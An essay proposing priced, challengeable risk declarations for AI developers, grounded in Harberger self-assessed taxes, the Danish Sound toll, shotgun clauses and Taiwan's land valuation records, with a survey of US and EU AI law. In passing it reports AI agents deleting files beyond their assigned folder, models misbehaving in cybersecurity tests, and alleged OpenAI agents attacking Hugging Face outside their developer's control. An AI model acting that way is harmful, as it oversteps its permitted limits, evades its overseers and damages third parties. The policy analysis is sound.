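# Self-Assessed AI Risk Declarations with Challenge Rights

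## What the scheme is and how developers state risk today

A self-assessed risk declaration is a binding statement by an AI developer of how risky its model is. Under the scheme, the developer would pay to make the declaration, and outsiders could challenge it and collect money if they proved it wrong. The idea comes from property taxation, where economists proposed letting owners state the value of their own land and then holding them to that figure.

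Suppose a company sells an AI agent that edits software on its customers' computers. The company declares that the agent deletes files outside its assigned folder at most once in 10,000 uses. It pays a fee that rises with this declared level, so declaring once in 1,000 would have cost more. A university laboratory then runs the agent 100,000 times on tasks the declaration covers. At the declared level, the laboratory would expect about ten such deletions, but it counts forty. It takes the runs to an adjudicator, the body that decides whether evidence refutes a declaration. If the adjudicator sides with the laboratory, the company pays a penalty and the laboratory receives part of it as a reward. The laboratory is called a challenger, it has used its challenge right, and its reproducible record of the forty deletions is called a demonstration.

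Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for an AI scheme like this, and no regulator runs one. Closely related mechanisms include bonds that a company forfeits if it does harm, bounties for people who find flaws in software, compulsory insurance, and claims that their makers back with a stake. The file-deleting agent and its numbers are illustrative.

The scheme has three parts: the declaration, its price and the challenge right. None of them works without the other two. If there is no price or challenge right, a company can declare whatever figure it likes. Adding only a fee makes matters worse, because the company then saves money by declaring a lower figure and faces no consequences for inventing one. Economists would expect under-declaration, meaning a stated risk lower than the company believes to be true.

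With a challenge right but no fee, a company could protect itself by overstating the risk, for example by declaring that its agent may delete files in half of all uses. No laboratory could refute that, and regulators would learn nothing from it. Embarrassment might deter some overstatement, since customers would avoid such an agent, but customers have less reason to care about harms to strangers. With a fee and a challenge right but no declaration, a laboratory that counted forty deletions would show only that the agent sometimes fails, which the company never denied.

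### The information problem

The scheme lets the company choose the number because the company knows the most: it trained the model, ran the internal tests and holds the records of use. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's AI law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that the companies building the most capable ("frontier") models hold much of the relevant technical expertise. For that reason, California trusts them to design their own risk management and has government bodies check it.

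Outsiders usually see less than the developer does. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, drew its September 2026 observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 from API access (sending the model requests through a programming interface) and some information from Anthropic. METR refers readers who want a broader view to a later assessment, for which it had much more internal information.

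The company also gains from a low figure. Low stated risk reassures customers and gives regulators less reason to delay a release, so the party best placed to estimate the risk also has the strongest motive to understate it. Some developers concede this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A regulator that sets the figure itself avoids this bias but has worse information. The declaration scheme is meant to use the company's knowledge while removing the profit from misreporting it.

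Tax authorities faced the same problem with land. Harberger (1965), in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, written for a 1962 conference in Santiago, wanted governments to tax property at its true economic value without relying on assessors whom owners could corrupt. The American economist's answer was to let each owner declare a value, put the declared values on public record, and impose a forced sale: the owner must sell to any bidder who offers, say, 20 percent more than the declared value. An owner who would not part with a farm for less than $150,000, but who declares $100,000 to save tax, can lose it for $120,000. Harberger called the scheme "simple and essentially foolproof" and expected it to cost almost nothing to administer. Lawyers, the same passage admits, objected strongly to making people sell against their will. Harberger's retort was that owners who had declared the price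 at which they would sell should not mind getting 20 percent more. (How honest the declared price turns out to be depends on the tax rate and on the chance that a bidder appears.)

Nobody can buy a failure rate, so the AI version replaces Harberger's forced sale with a challenge. Harberger's bidder needs only money and a private opinion of what the farm is worth, and no one has to rule on whether that opinion is correct. Because a challenger has to prove a fact about a model to a third party, the 1965 proposal's claim of negligible administrative cost does not carry over to the AI version.

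### Words in place of numbers

Developers already publish statements about risk, some of them long and careful. Anthropic is a good example because it has repeatedly rated the risk of misalignment, which here means that a model in a high-stakes setting acts on aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic rated the overall risk of Claude Opus 4.6 as "Very low but not negligible". In April 2026, it rated the risk of Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic (2026) first described the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "low" in the summary of their system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's testing. On June 25, the company corrected the word to "very low" to match a later section of the card. In August, it raised the rating to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which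 models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), kept the rating at "low". So did the company's November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory's entry on the model.

The ratings do convey some information. The August change followed real incidents, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) treated it as news. But the scale has very few steps. In April the company believed that risk had risen but had to say so in an added clause because the rating had not changed. A rating of "low" in both September and November could hide a doubling or halving of risk. The company also used "low" by mistake in June, before adopting it as its actual finding in August. If a rule had tied a fee to the declared level,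 the mistaken rating and the intended one would have carried different fees, and somebody would have checked which was correct.

The supporting reasoning is also expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment of a hidden and pervasive kind is "very unlikely". It bases that conclusion on four claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". This is legitimate, since several weaker pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion. However, a reader who disagrees cannot tell what probability "somewhat unlikely" stands for or how far the four claims depend on each other, and so cannot show that they were combined incorrectly.

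The practice can fairly be defended for catastrophes, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a figure such as 0.3 percent might suggest knowledge that the company lacks. This defence doesn't apply to file deletions, because a laboratory can produce enough of them to calculate a rate.

So far, only people the company invites may contest the rating, though other critics can publish objections on their own, for example in a blog post. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR discloses these terms at the top of the page. The evaluation tested the model's ability to automate AI research, not the misalignment rating. Anthropic showed the text it redacted from its public April report to an internal Stress-Testing Team.

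AI safety researchers also discuss the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Critics can challenge more in a step-by-step argument than in a single adjective. But the argument need not end in a number, and publishing it does not give outsiders a right to a ruling on whether it holds.

### What the law asks for, and what a false statement costs

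California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports on their models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), those reports must disclose the results of the company's catastrophic-risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators, and a system card containing this information is enough. The company must also send a state agency its assessments of the risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. The statute sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not require a numerical estimate of likelihood, so a word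 such as "low" appears to be enough.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Members of the public may report critical safety incidents, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and employees have a protected channel for warnings. Neither route pays a reward or obliges anyone to rule on whether a published risk statement is true. The California Legislature exempted the internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, so outsiders have even less access to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step, but they too want California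 to strengthen the bodies that evaluate and assess models.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue have lighter reporting duties. For companies with full reporting duties, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

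For anyone designing a challenge scheme, the exemption matters more than the cap. Forty deletions in 100,000 runs prove that the agent company's figure of once in 10,000 was wrong, but not that anyone lied. Under SB 53, the company would owe nothing if it had sincerely and reasonably believed its figure, whereas a challenge scheme would penalize it for the error regardless. That is harsher on honest mistakes, but it means the challenger doesn't have to prove what the company believed, which an outsider with no access to company email can hardly do.

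The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit against OpenAI in mid-November over its safety assurances. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that in July 2026, hundreds of agents running on such models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. These are allegations, but they show what contesting a safety claim involves today. "Strict control" contains no rate that anyone could test, so the dispute came after the harm, and the state's lawyers had to bring it. The complaint also reports OpenAI's own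 account that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face raised the alarm. If so, even an honest declaration from the company best placed to know would have been wrong.

Private groups have also gone to court. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on November 12. The coalition wants to halt further development, a far larger demand than correcting one false figure.

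Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027. From that date, according to Davis Polk, frontier developers must file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. The amendments bring the Act into line with SB 53, and like SB 53 it appears to let developers describe the likelihood of harm in their own words. The Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. One difference from SB 53 that may matter to a designer is that the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules as well as enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*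 (2026) explains. It is unclear whether the department could use that authority to require developers to state the likelihood of harm as a number.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states face federal resistance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. A state that added fees and penalties to its reporting requirements would be an obvious target.

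In the European Union, developers may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code that gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the safety chapter estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, and may do so in figures or in words. Firms that build products on a model may complain to the European Commission's AI Office, and a panel of scientists may send it alerts, but neither is rewarded for doing so. The Act's penalties for false statements are far higher than those in the American laws. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information in answer to the Commission's request. The Commission still has to establish negligence,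 though that is a lower bar than bad faith.

At the federal level, the United States has only voluntary commitments and proposed legislation. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says it creates no legally binding rules. A draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers in October would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Like SB 53, the draft bill sets numerical thresholds for the harm but describes its likelihood only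 in words.

Amodei's own outline followed at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which presents it as an early sketch of possible legislation. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment every time they begin training a new frontier model or put one to internal use, which would catch risks well before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block training or release. In Stanton's summary, the five principles include neither a numerical risk level nor a fixed penalty for a wrong assessment. They address the information problem by embedding evaluators in each company, with roughly the access of an employee, so that the evaluators would see much of what the company sees. A challenger in a declaration scheme may have only the model's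 public interface and the prospect of a reward. That could be enough to count deleted files, but it would not have shown what OpenAI's experimental agents were doing in July.

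## Why a forced sale can make a declared price honest

Harberger expected the tax to keep owners from declaring too much and the threat of a forced sale to keep them from declaring too little. Owners will declare the true value only if the two pressures balance at that value.

### The condition for an honest price

Take an owner to whom a farm is worth v, so that she would gladly sell for more than v and would regret selling for less. She declares a price p and pays tax on it at the rate t, a bill of tp. During the year, a buyer willing to pay p turns up with probability L(p), and she then has to sell. L(p) falls as p rises, because fewer people will pay a higher price. She keeps the farm with probability 1 − L(p), and otherwise holds p in cash. Her expected payoff is

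(1 − L(p))v + L(p)p − tp

which rearranges to

(1 − t)v + (L(p) − t)(p − v).

Her declared price doesn't affect (1 − t)v, so only the product at the end matters to her. That product is the difference between the chance of a sale and the tax rate, multiplied by the difference between the declared price and the true value. It is zero if she declares exactly v.

Suppose the tax rate t happens to equal L(v), the chance that someone will pay v, which is what the farm is worth to its owner. Declaring a price p instead of v changes her expected payoff by (L(p) − t)(p − v). If p is above v, the chance of a sale, L(p), falls below t, so the product is negative and she loses. If p is below v, L(p) rises above t but p − v is negative, so she loses again. She therefore does best by declaring v.

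If t is higher than L(v), a price slightly below v makes both gaps negative, so their product is positive and she gains by under-declaring. If t is lower than L(v), a price slightly above v makes both gaps positive, and she gains by over-declaring. So the best declaration equals v only when t = L(v).

Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, prove this as their first theorem. In their explanation, the owner in effect sells a share L(p) of the farm to buyers and buys a share t back from the government, both at the price she names. When the two shares are equal, she has no reason to push the price either way. Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, make the same point with an example. If the tax rate and the yearly chance of a sale are both 30 percent, adding a dollar to the declared price raises both the owner's expected sale revenue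 and her tax by 30 cents.

An invented example illustrates the size of the errors. The farm is worth $100,000 to its owner. A possible buyer appears in one year out of five, and the most that buyer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $200,000. The chance that a buyer willing to pay $100,000 appears in a given year is therefore 10 percent. In the right-hand column, buyers appear half as often.

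| Yearly tax rate | Best declaration, buyer in one year of five | Best declaration, buyer in one year of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 5% | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 15% | $75,000 | $0 |

A 10 percent tax leads the owner to declare the farm's full value in one district, but only half its value in a district with half as many buyers. With a 15 percent tax and few buyers, her best choice is to declare a value of zero and accept a one-in-ten chance of having to give the farm away.

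The incentive is also weak when the declared price is close to the true value. At 10 percent in the busier district, an owner who declares $75,000 or $125,000 instead of $100,000 loses only $625 a year on average, so the owner has little reason to spend money on a careful valuation.

Owners differ too, and they all face the same tax rate. At 10 percent in the busier district, a neighbour whose farm is worth $60,000 to him declares $80,000, and another who values hers at $140,000 declares $120,000, so the declared prices bunch toward the middle. Weyl and Zhang make the general point that no single rate can make every owner truthful, although a rate equal to the average chance of sale comes close to moving assets to the people who value them most. An official could undo the bunching in this example by doubling each declared price and subtracting $100,000, but finding that formula would require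 knowing how often buyers come and what they will pay.

The 20 percent premium in Harberger's version changes what an honest owner declares, because she cares about the sum she would receive. At the best tax rate, which is now 12 percent instead of 10, she declares about $83,000 so that a forced sale would pay her $100,000.

### One buyer, who is also the tax collector

The discussion so far has assumed that buyers behave in fixed ways. *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that a workable scheme must penalise overvaluation as well as undervaluation, and must also give the right incentives to whoever forces the sale. According to the essay, constraining both sides at once is far harder than constraining one.

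The Danish crown's toll on ships passing through the Sound, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, is a good test case because the king both collected the tax and held the right to buy. A skipper declared the value of his cargo and paid toll on that figure, unless the king chose to buy the cargo at that price. *De speltheorie van de Sonttol* ("the game theory of the Sound toll"; Haan, Heijnen and colleagues, 2008) treats this as a game in which whatever the king gains, the skipper loses. The skipper knows the cargo's value, v, but the king knows only what cargoes are worth on average. The skipper declares a value, m, and the king either takes the toll, tm, where t is the toll rate, or buys the cargo for m and gains v − m.

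In one equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the king buys with probability t/(1 + t) whatever the skipper declares, and the skipper declares v/(1 + t). With a toll of 25 percent, the king buys one cargo in five and skippers declare 80 percent of their cargo's value.

Suppose the toll is 25% and a skipper declares a cargo worth 1,000 dalers at 800. The king gains 200 whether he takes the toll or buys the cargo for 800, so he may as well buy at random. If he buys one time in five, a skipper who declares 700 pays 175 in toll four times out of five and loses 300 on the sale the other time, for an average loss of 200. A skipper who declares the full 1,000 pays 250 in toll four times out of five and loses nothing when the king buys, which also averages 200. The skipper therefore has no financial reason to prefer either declaration.

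(The king's odds are t/(1 + t), where the farmer's condition had plain t, because a skipper whose cargo the king buys pays no toll. The farmer pays her tax whether or not she sells.)

In this equilibrium, every skipper understates the value of his cargo by the same proportion, so the king can allow for it when he sets the toll. At a toll of t, he collects t/(1 + t) of the true value, or 20 percent when the toll is 25 percent. To collect a target share t*, he sets the toll at t*/(1 − t*). The correction hardly matters at the one or two percent that the Danes actually charged. With a 2 percent toll, skippers declare 98 percent of the value and the king buys about one cargo in fifty. The later published version, *Sound taxation?* (Haan, Heijnen and colleagues, 2012), concludes that the rule does not make skippers tell the truth but does let the authorities implement a given tax rate.

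This is less reassuring for someone who wants information instead of revenue. The game has many other equilibria, and Haan and colleagues find that expected revenue is the same in all of them, but how much the king learns varies. Suppose that cargoes are worth 1,000 dalers on average and that every skipper declares 800. The king gets 200 from the toll or an average of 200 from buying, so he loses nothing on average by buying one cargo in five. A skipper carrying 1,500 dalers' worth of silk then pays 160 in expected toll and loses an expected 140 from a purchase, which together make 20 percent of the silk's value. A skipper with 500 dalers' worth of grain also pays 20 percent on average. Everyone pays the intended rate on average, but the king learns nothing from the declarations about what each cargo is worth.

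Storing and reselling cargo costs money, and the king may get less for it than the skipper would. Haan and colleagues find that he can still reach his target net of those costs. They are less comfortable extending the rule to houses and land, because the purchases happen at random and do not punish anyone for a false declaration. In their version for income tax, the authority audits a fixed share of returns, chosen without regard to the income declared, and charges the correct tax plus a fine where it finds understatement. This also yields the intended rate. A challenge to an AI developer's declaration is more like this audit than the king's purchase.

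Sun Yat-sen, later the first president of the Chinese republic, proposed a land tax on the same principle in 1905. Owners would declare the value of their land, and the state could buy it at that value. *An analysis of Dr. Sun Yat-sen's self-assessment scheme for land taxation* (Niou and Tan, 1994) examines this version, which was later used in Taiwan. Only the government could force a sale under this scheme, so L(p) depended on the decisions of a single body rather than on a market. The farmer's condition suggests two ways the scheme could fail. If owners believe that the treasury is short of money, or that officials dislike taking people's land, L(p) is close to zero at every price, and even a small tax gives owners reason to declare next to nothing. If an owner knows that the state is about to run a railway across her field, L(p) is close to one over a wide range of prices, and she declares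 the most she thinks the state will pay. Officials therefore have to buy often enough for owners to take the threat seriously, without letting any owner predict a purchase.

### Moving property to better users, at a cost to investment

Posner and Weyl revived the forced sale to reduce what they call the monopoly power that comes with all private property. In the table above, an untaxed owner asks $150,000 for a farm that she values at $100,000. A buyer who would pay $130,000 goes away, although both would have gained from a sale at any price between $100,000 and $130,000. A tax on the declared price pushes the asking price down, so more of these sales go through.

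The same tax discourages owners from improving what they own. In Posner and Weyl's example, a $75,000 investment would raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000, for the owner and for any buyer. If the tax rate and the chance of sale are both 30 percent, the owner would honestly declare the new value and pay $30,000 more in tax. She would keep only $70,000 of the gain, which is less than the investment costs, so she does not invest. At a 10 percent tax rate she would keep $90,000 and invest, but she would also declare a price higher than the asset is worth to her.

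Their argument for the lower rate is that the most valuable sales are recovered first. When an owner slightly lowers an inflated price, she gains buyers who value the asset far more than she does. As the price approaches her own value, each additional sale benefits the buyer and seller less. The loss from overpricing grows with the square of the markup, and the loss from discouraged investment grows with the square of the tax rate. If a 30 percent tax would remove the markup altogether, a 10 percent tax cuts it by about a third. That leaves four-ninths of the original loss from overpricing, so the 10 percent tax recovers five-ninths of the possible gain while doing only a ninth of the damage to investment that the 30 percent tax would do.

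Investments that take years to pay off lose more of their return, because the owner pays tax on the higher value every year while she waits. Weyl and Zhang show that at a tax rate of t, an owner keeps a fraction (1 − t)^(n + 1) of a benefit that arrives n years later. For a benefit ten years away, she keeps about 76 percent at a tax rate of 2.5 percent and about 45 percent at 7 percent.

Weyl and Zhang draw a rule of thumb from this trade-off: set the tax at about half the rate at which similar assets already change hands. Roughly 5 percent of American manufacturing plants get new owners each year, so the rule suggests a tax of 2.5 percent. They checked the rule in simulations of an asset market. When improvements made up 40 percent of an asset's value, the best rate was 3.5 percent, which raised the total value that people got from the assets by about 4 percent. A rate of 2.5 percent did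 almost as well. Under other assumptions the best rate ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percent, and 2.5 percent always achieved at least three-quarters of the possible gain. Posner and Weyl, who also count the good that the revenue could do, would set the rate at about 7 percent for business assets, and they estimate that this would take around 60 percent of all income from capital.

They would also vary the rate by type of property. Radio spectrum and gadgets, which ought to change hands often, would bear a high tax, and brand names and family heirlooms a low one. They want only a few broad categories because they fear that owners would otherwise argue their way into the low-tax ones. In a very narrow category, owners might also declare high prices to slow sales and so lower the tax rate that officials calculate from those sales.

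The rule of thumb deliberately allows false declarations, which matters for anyone borrowing the scheme for AI. With t at half the turnover rate, it is well below L(v) for most owners, so they declare more than the true value. Weyl and Zhang accept this because they want the tax to make assets change hands. Earlier writers saw self-assessment as a way to find out what property was worth, but the 2016 paper calls the tax "difficult to use as an instrument for value revelation".

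Low rates also make sabotage less likely. An owner who has declared less than the true value doesn't want a buyer, and may damage the property in some way that only a buyer would mind. Weyl and Zhang answer that at the low rates they recommend, most owners have declared more than the true value and would be glad to sell. That answer is sound for property, but a regulator who raises the rate to get accurate figures can't rely on it, because some owners will then be under-declaring.

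Weyl and Zhang later moved away from declared prices. *Depreciating Licenses* (2021) proposes that the government take back a share of a licence at regular intervals and auction the whole licence. An owner who outbids everyone pays the government its share of the second-highest bid, and an owner who loses receives the rest of that bid from the winner. The payment thus depends on what somebody else offered. They still find that self-assessment pushes inflated prices down harder at any given rate, but the best rate differs from seller to seller, and a rate set too high makes the allocation of assets worse.

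### Buyers and owners who do not fit the model

In the farm example, the land is worth different amounts to different buyers. Suppose instead that the farm has a single market value of $100,000, known to the owner and to every dealer in the district, and that a dealer comes by in one year out of five. Dealers buy at any price under $100,000 and never above it. At a tax rate of 10 percent, an owner who declares $99,000 saves $100 in tax but takes a one-in-five chance of losing $1,000, an average loss of $200. Declaring more than $100,000 only adds to her tax. Declaring exactly $100,000 is therefore her best choice at 10 percent, and at any other positive rate below 20 percent.

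The designer's job is much easier when buyers can see the true value and care about nothing else, because the tax rate then only has to stay below the chance that such a buyer shows up. If buyers each have a private opinion, the rate has to equal L(v) exactly.

Real buyers usually know less than the owner. A dealer who cannot tell good soil from bad cannot pick out the farms with dishonest prices, so he is like the Danish king, who bought at accurate and inaccurate declared prices alike. He may also suspect that a cheap farm has a hidden defect and stay away, which lowers L(p), makes under-declaration safer, and gives owners a reason to encourage the suspicion.

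Attachment causes a different problem. A family in the busier district, where no buyer will pay more than $200,000, might be unwilling to sell its farm for less than $250,000. At a 10 percent tax, the family does best to declare $175,000. It then runs a 2.5 percent chance each year, or about 22 percent over ten years, of losing the farm for $75,000 less than it is worth to them. Harberger thought such owners should not mind a sale, but this family declared $175,000 to save tax and would mind very much if the farm were sold at that price.

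A family that valued the farm at $1 million would declare $200,000, the lowest price at which no one would buy it, without risking a forced sale. The tax office would learn from that figure what the richest buyer in the district would pay, but not what the farm is worth to the family.

Posner and Weyl propose a low tax rate for heirlooms and keepsakes, with some checking that an object belongs in the category. They concede that a uniform rate suits such things badly, because their value to the owner can collapse overnight, as when an heirloom passes to an heir who does not care for it. Weyl and Zhang add that the rule of thumb, which sets the tax at half the turnover rate, already produces a low tax on things people are attached to, because people rarely sell them. They also suggest that people who expected to lose their cars to a buyer would personalise them less and grow less fond of them.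 They consider this efficient, though that will not reassure some owners, such as family farmers.

L(p) counts only people who can pay, so a tenant who would farm the land better than its owner but cannot get a bank loan poses no threat to her. If half the possible buyers in the busier district cannot raise the cash, the right-hand column of the table applies there too. At 10 percent, the owner then declares $50,000, and a buyer with cash may get the farm for half its value to her. Weyl and Zhang list shortage of cash among the reasons the tax may suit housing less well than business assets. Posner and Weyl admit that where there is only one plausible buyer, that buyer and the owner can agree on a low declaration and share the tax they save. They think such deals are fragile, since the buyer can always break the agreement and take the property at the low price.

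The scheme must also settle what counts as a single item. Posner and Weyl imagine a collector with a three-panel painting whose panels are worth $1 million each alone and $10 million together. If she must price each panel separately, she has to declare most of the $10 million on every one, because losing any panel would spoil the set, and this raises her tax bill. Posner and Weyl would let her list the set as one item. They think owners would not bundle everything they have, because a buyer could take it all if the single price were too low.

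### When one partner knows more

A buy-sell clause, also called a shotgun clause or Texas shoot-out, is a private version of the forced sale between business partners. If two equal partners fall out, one names a price for a half share, and the other must either sell or buy at that price. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, wrote that the possibility of ending up on either side "keeps the first mover honest". Researchers have studied the role of what each side knows more closely here than in most other forced sales.

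*Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) examines the case where a business is worth the same to both partners but only one of them knows how much. Suppose, as in the paper's laboratory experiment, that it is worth between $600 and $1,200 once a single owner runs it. If the informed partner names the price, there is an equilibrium in which she names exactly half the true value. The other partner learns the value from her price and, having no reason to prefer either side, buys or sells with equal probability. Either way, each partner ends up with half the value. If she named $50 too much, she would gain $50 if he bought and lose $50 if he sold, so on average she would gain nothing.

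If the ignorant partner has to name the price, his best choice is $450, half the average value of the business. The informed partner then buys when the business is worth more than $900 and sells when it is worth less. Over many cases, she averages $525 and he averages $375.

So the clause works fairly when the better-informed party names the price, as the AI developer would in a declaration scheme. But the informed partner's honesty has the same weakness as the skipper's, because she does equally well naming the true price or others near it. Landeo and Spier note another equilibrium in which she names $450 whatever the business is worth. Each partner still receives the same amount on average, but the uninformed one learns nothing from the price.

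Landeo and Spier (2013) tested the two arrangements on paid volunteers in *Shotguns and Deadlocks*. Outcomes were fair when the informed partner had to name the price and unfair when the uninformed partner did. The details matched theory less closely. In the sessions reported in their shorter paper, informed partners' prices rose with the value of the business, but they were closer to a fair split when the business was worth little than when it was worth a lot. Those sessions involved 36 students, so the results are suggestive at best.

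Most contracts do not say who must name the price, so each partner may wait for the other to do it. Landeo and Spier's theory predicted that neither partner would name a price in 12 percent of cases. In the laboratory, neither did in 24 percent, and those partners lost the gain from ending their deadlock. Landeo and Spier suggest that this reluctance may help to explain why partners rarely invoke such clauses. A scheme that requires the informed party to declare avoids this problem.

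Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, study partners who know what the business is worth to themselves but not to each other. The partner who names the price overstates a low valuation and understates a high one. If valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million, a partner who values the whole business at $200,000 names $175,000 for a half share instead of $100,000. One who values it at $800,000 names $325,000 instead of $400,000. Only a partner who values it at $500,000, the midpoint, names half her valuation.

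The farmer's condition applies here too. A partner who owns half of the business is like an owner facing a 50 percent tax. That rate equals the chance that the other partner values the business more highly only if the first partner's own valuation is in the middle. Declared farm prices bunch for the same reason.

Bauch and Riedel then consider a partner who names the price cautiously because she is unsure whether the other partner will buy or sell. She tends toward naming exactly half her own valuation, because that price gives her the same payoff either way. The more uncertain she is, the wider the range of valuations at which she names exactly half. The same reasoning applies to the farmer. If she declares her true value v, she ends the year with (1 − t)v whether or not a buyer appears, and any other declaration leaves her worse off in one of the two cases. An owner who cannot estimate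 how many buyers there are, and who wants above all to avoid the worse outcome, should therefore declare her true value at any tax rate. Only owners who think they know the odds of a sale have a reason to declare anything else, and a large company with good lawyers is more likely than a farmer to be one of them.

Caution does not help a partner who is short of money. Suppose each half of a business is worth $500,000, and one partner is rich while the other could not borrow $300,000. The rich partner can name a price of $300,000, knowing that the other will have to sell. *Judicial Resolution of Business Deadlock* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) lists unequal finances, information and ability among the conditions under which these clauses can produce unfair results. Landeo and Spier would therefore have courts order the procedure once the partners are in dispute. By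 then a judge can find out which partner knows more and which has the money, whereas the people who draft a partnership agreement have to guess years in advance.

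## What happened where self-assessment was tried

Taiwan put Sun Yat-sen's proposal into law in 1954, and its officials recorded what owners declared in successive rounds. These records show how owners set their declarations when they doubt that anyone will buy at the price they name. The Danish records cover tolls thoroughly but don't make clear how often the king bought a cargo.

### The rule in Taiwan

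Sun wanted owners to declare any value they liked for their land. He thought government valuers would fail in China because people there dreaded lawsuits and official business, and would resent visiting a government office twice to settle the value of a plot. *我國地價公告制度之研究* (劉, 2012), a master's thesis on Taiwan's official land values, recounts that his successors trusted owners less. Under the Land Law, officials sampled recent prices and rents and published a standard value for each grade of land. *A Successful Use of Taxation to Promote Land Reform* (Brown, 1967) reports that an owner's declared value could not differ from the standard value by more than 20 percent. The 1946 version of the law also reversed the forced sale, so that an owner who thought the standard value too high, even after taking off 20 percent, could ask the government to buy the land at that value.

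The 1954 Act applied to cities, and officials first used it in 1956. They again published an official figure, the posted value, and owners then had at least 30 days to declare their own. If someone failed to declare even after a reminder, officials used the posted value. If the local valuation committee thought a declaration too low, the owner could submit another. The government could buy the land at the owner's price only if this second figure was more than 20 percent below the posted value, and private buyers had no such right.

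The government could also take land for roads and other public works, and it often based compensation on the declared value, although some statutes used other standards. An owner who declared too little therefore risked losing the land at a low price through either a punitive purchase or an ordinary taking. An owner who declared more paid more yearly tax. The basic rate was 1.5 percent at first, 0.7 percent after 1958 and 1.5 percent again from 1964, with a top rate of 7 percent for the largest holdings, according to Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964). The same article reports that up to 1964 the government had bought no land at declared values, "because of technical difficulties".

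In February 1964, the legislature let officials tax land at the posted value instead of buying it if the owner's second figure was still too low. In a heated debate, many legislators objected that this betrayed Sun's teaching. The change spared officials purchases they could not carry out, but owners now knew that the worst likely result of a very low declaration was an ordinary tax bill.

Collecting the declarations took a lot of work. In the summer of 1964, the land bureau mobilised 12,000 workers, and most clerks stayed until midnight as the deadline approached. Harberger, writing at about the same time, expected self-assessment to cost almost nothing to run.

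### What owners declared

Owners had a strong reason to declare exactly 80 percent of the posted value, because a higher figure meant more tax and a lower one could lead to a purchase or to a tax bill based on the full posted value. The counts in the table come from 劉's thesis.

| Round | Plots declared | At the posted value | Below it, but at least 80% | Above it | Under 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
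| 1964, cities | 762,330 | 33.5% | 65.2% | 1.3% | 0.09% |
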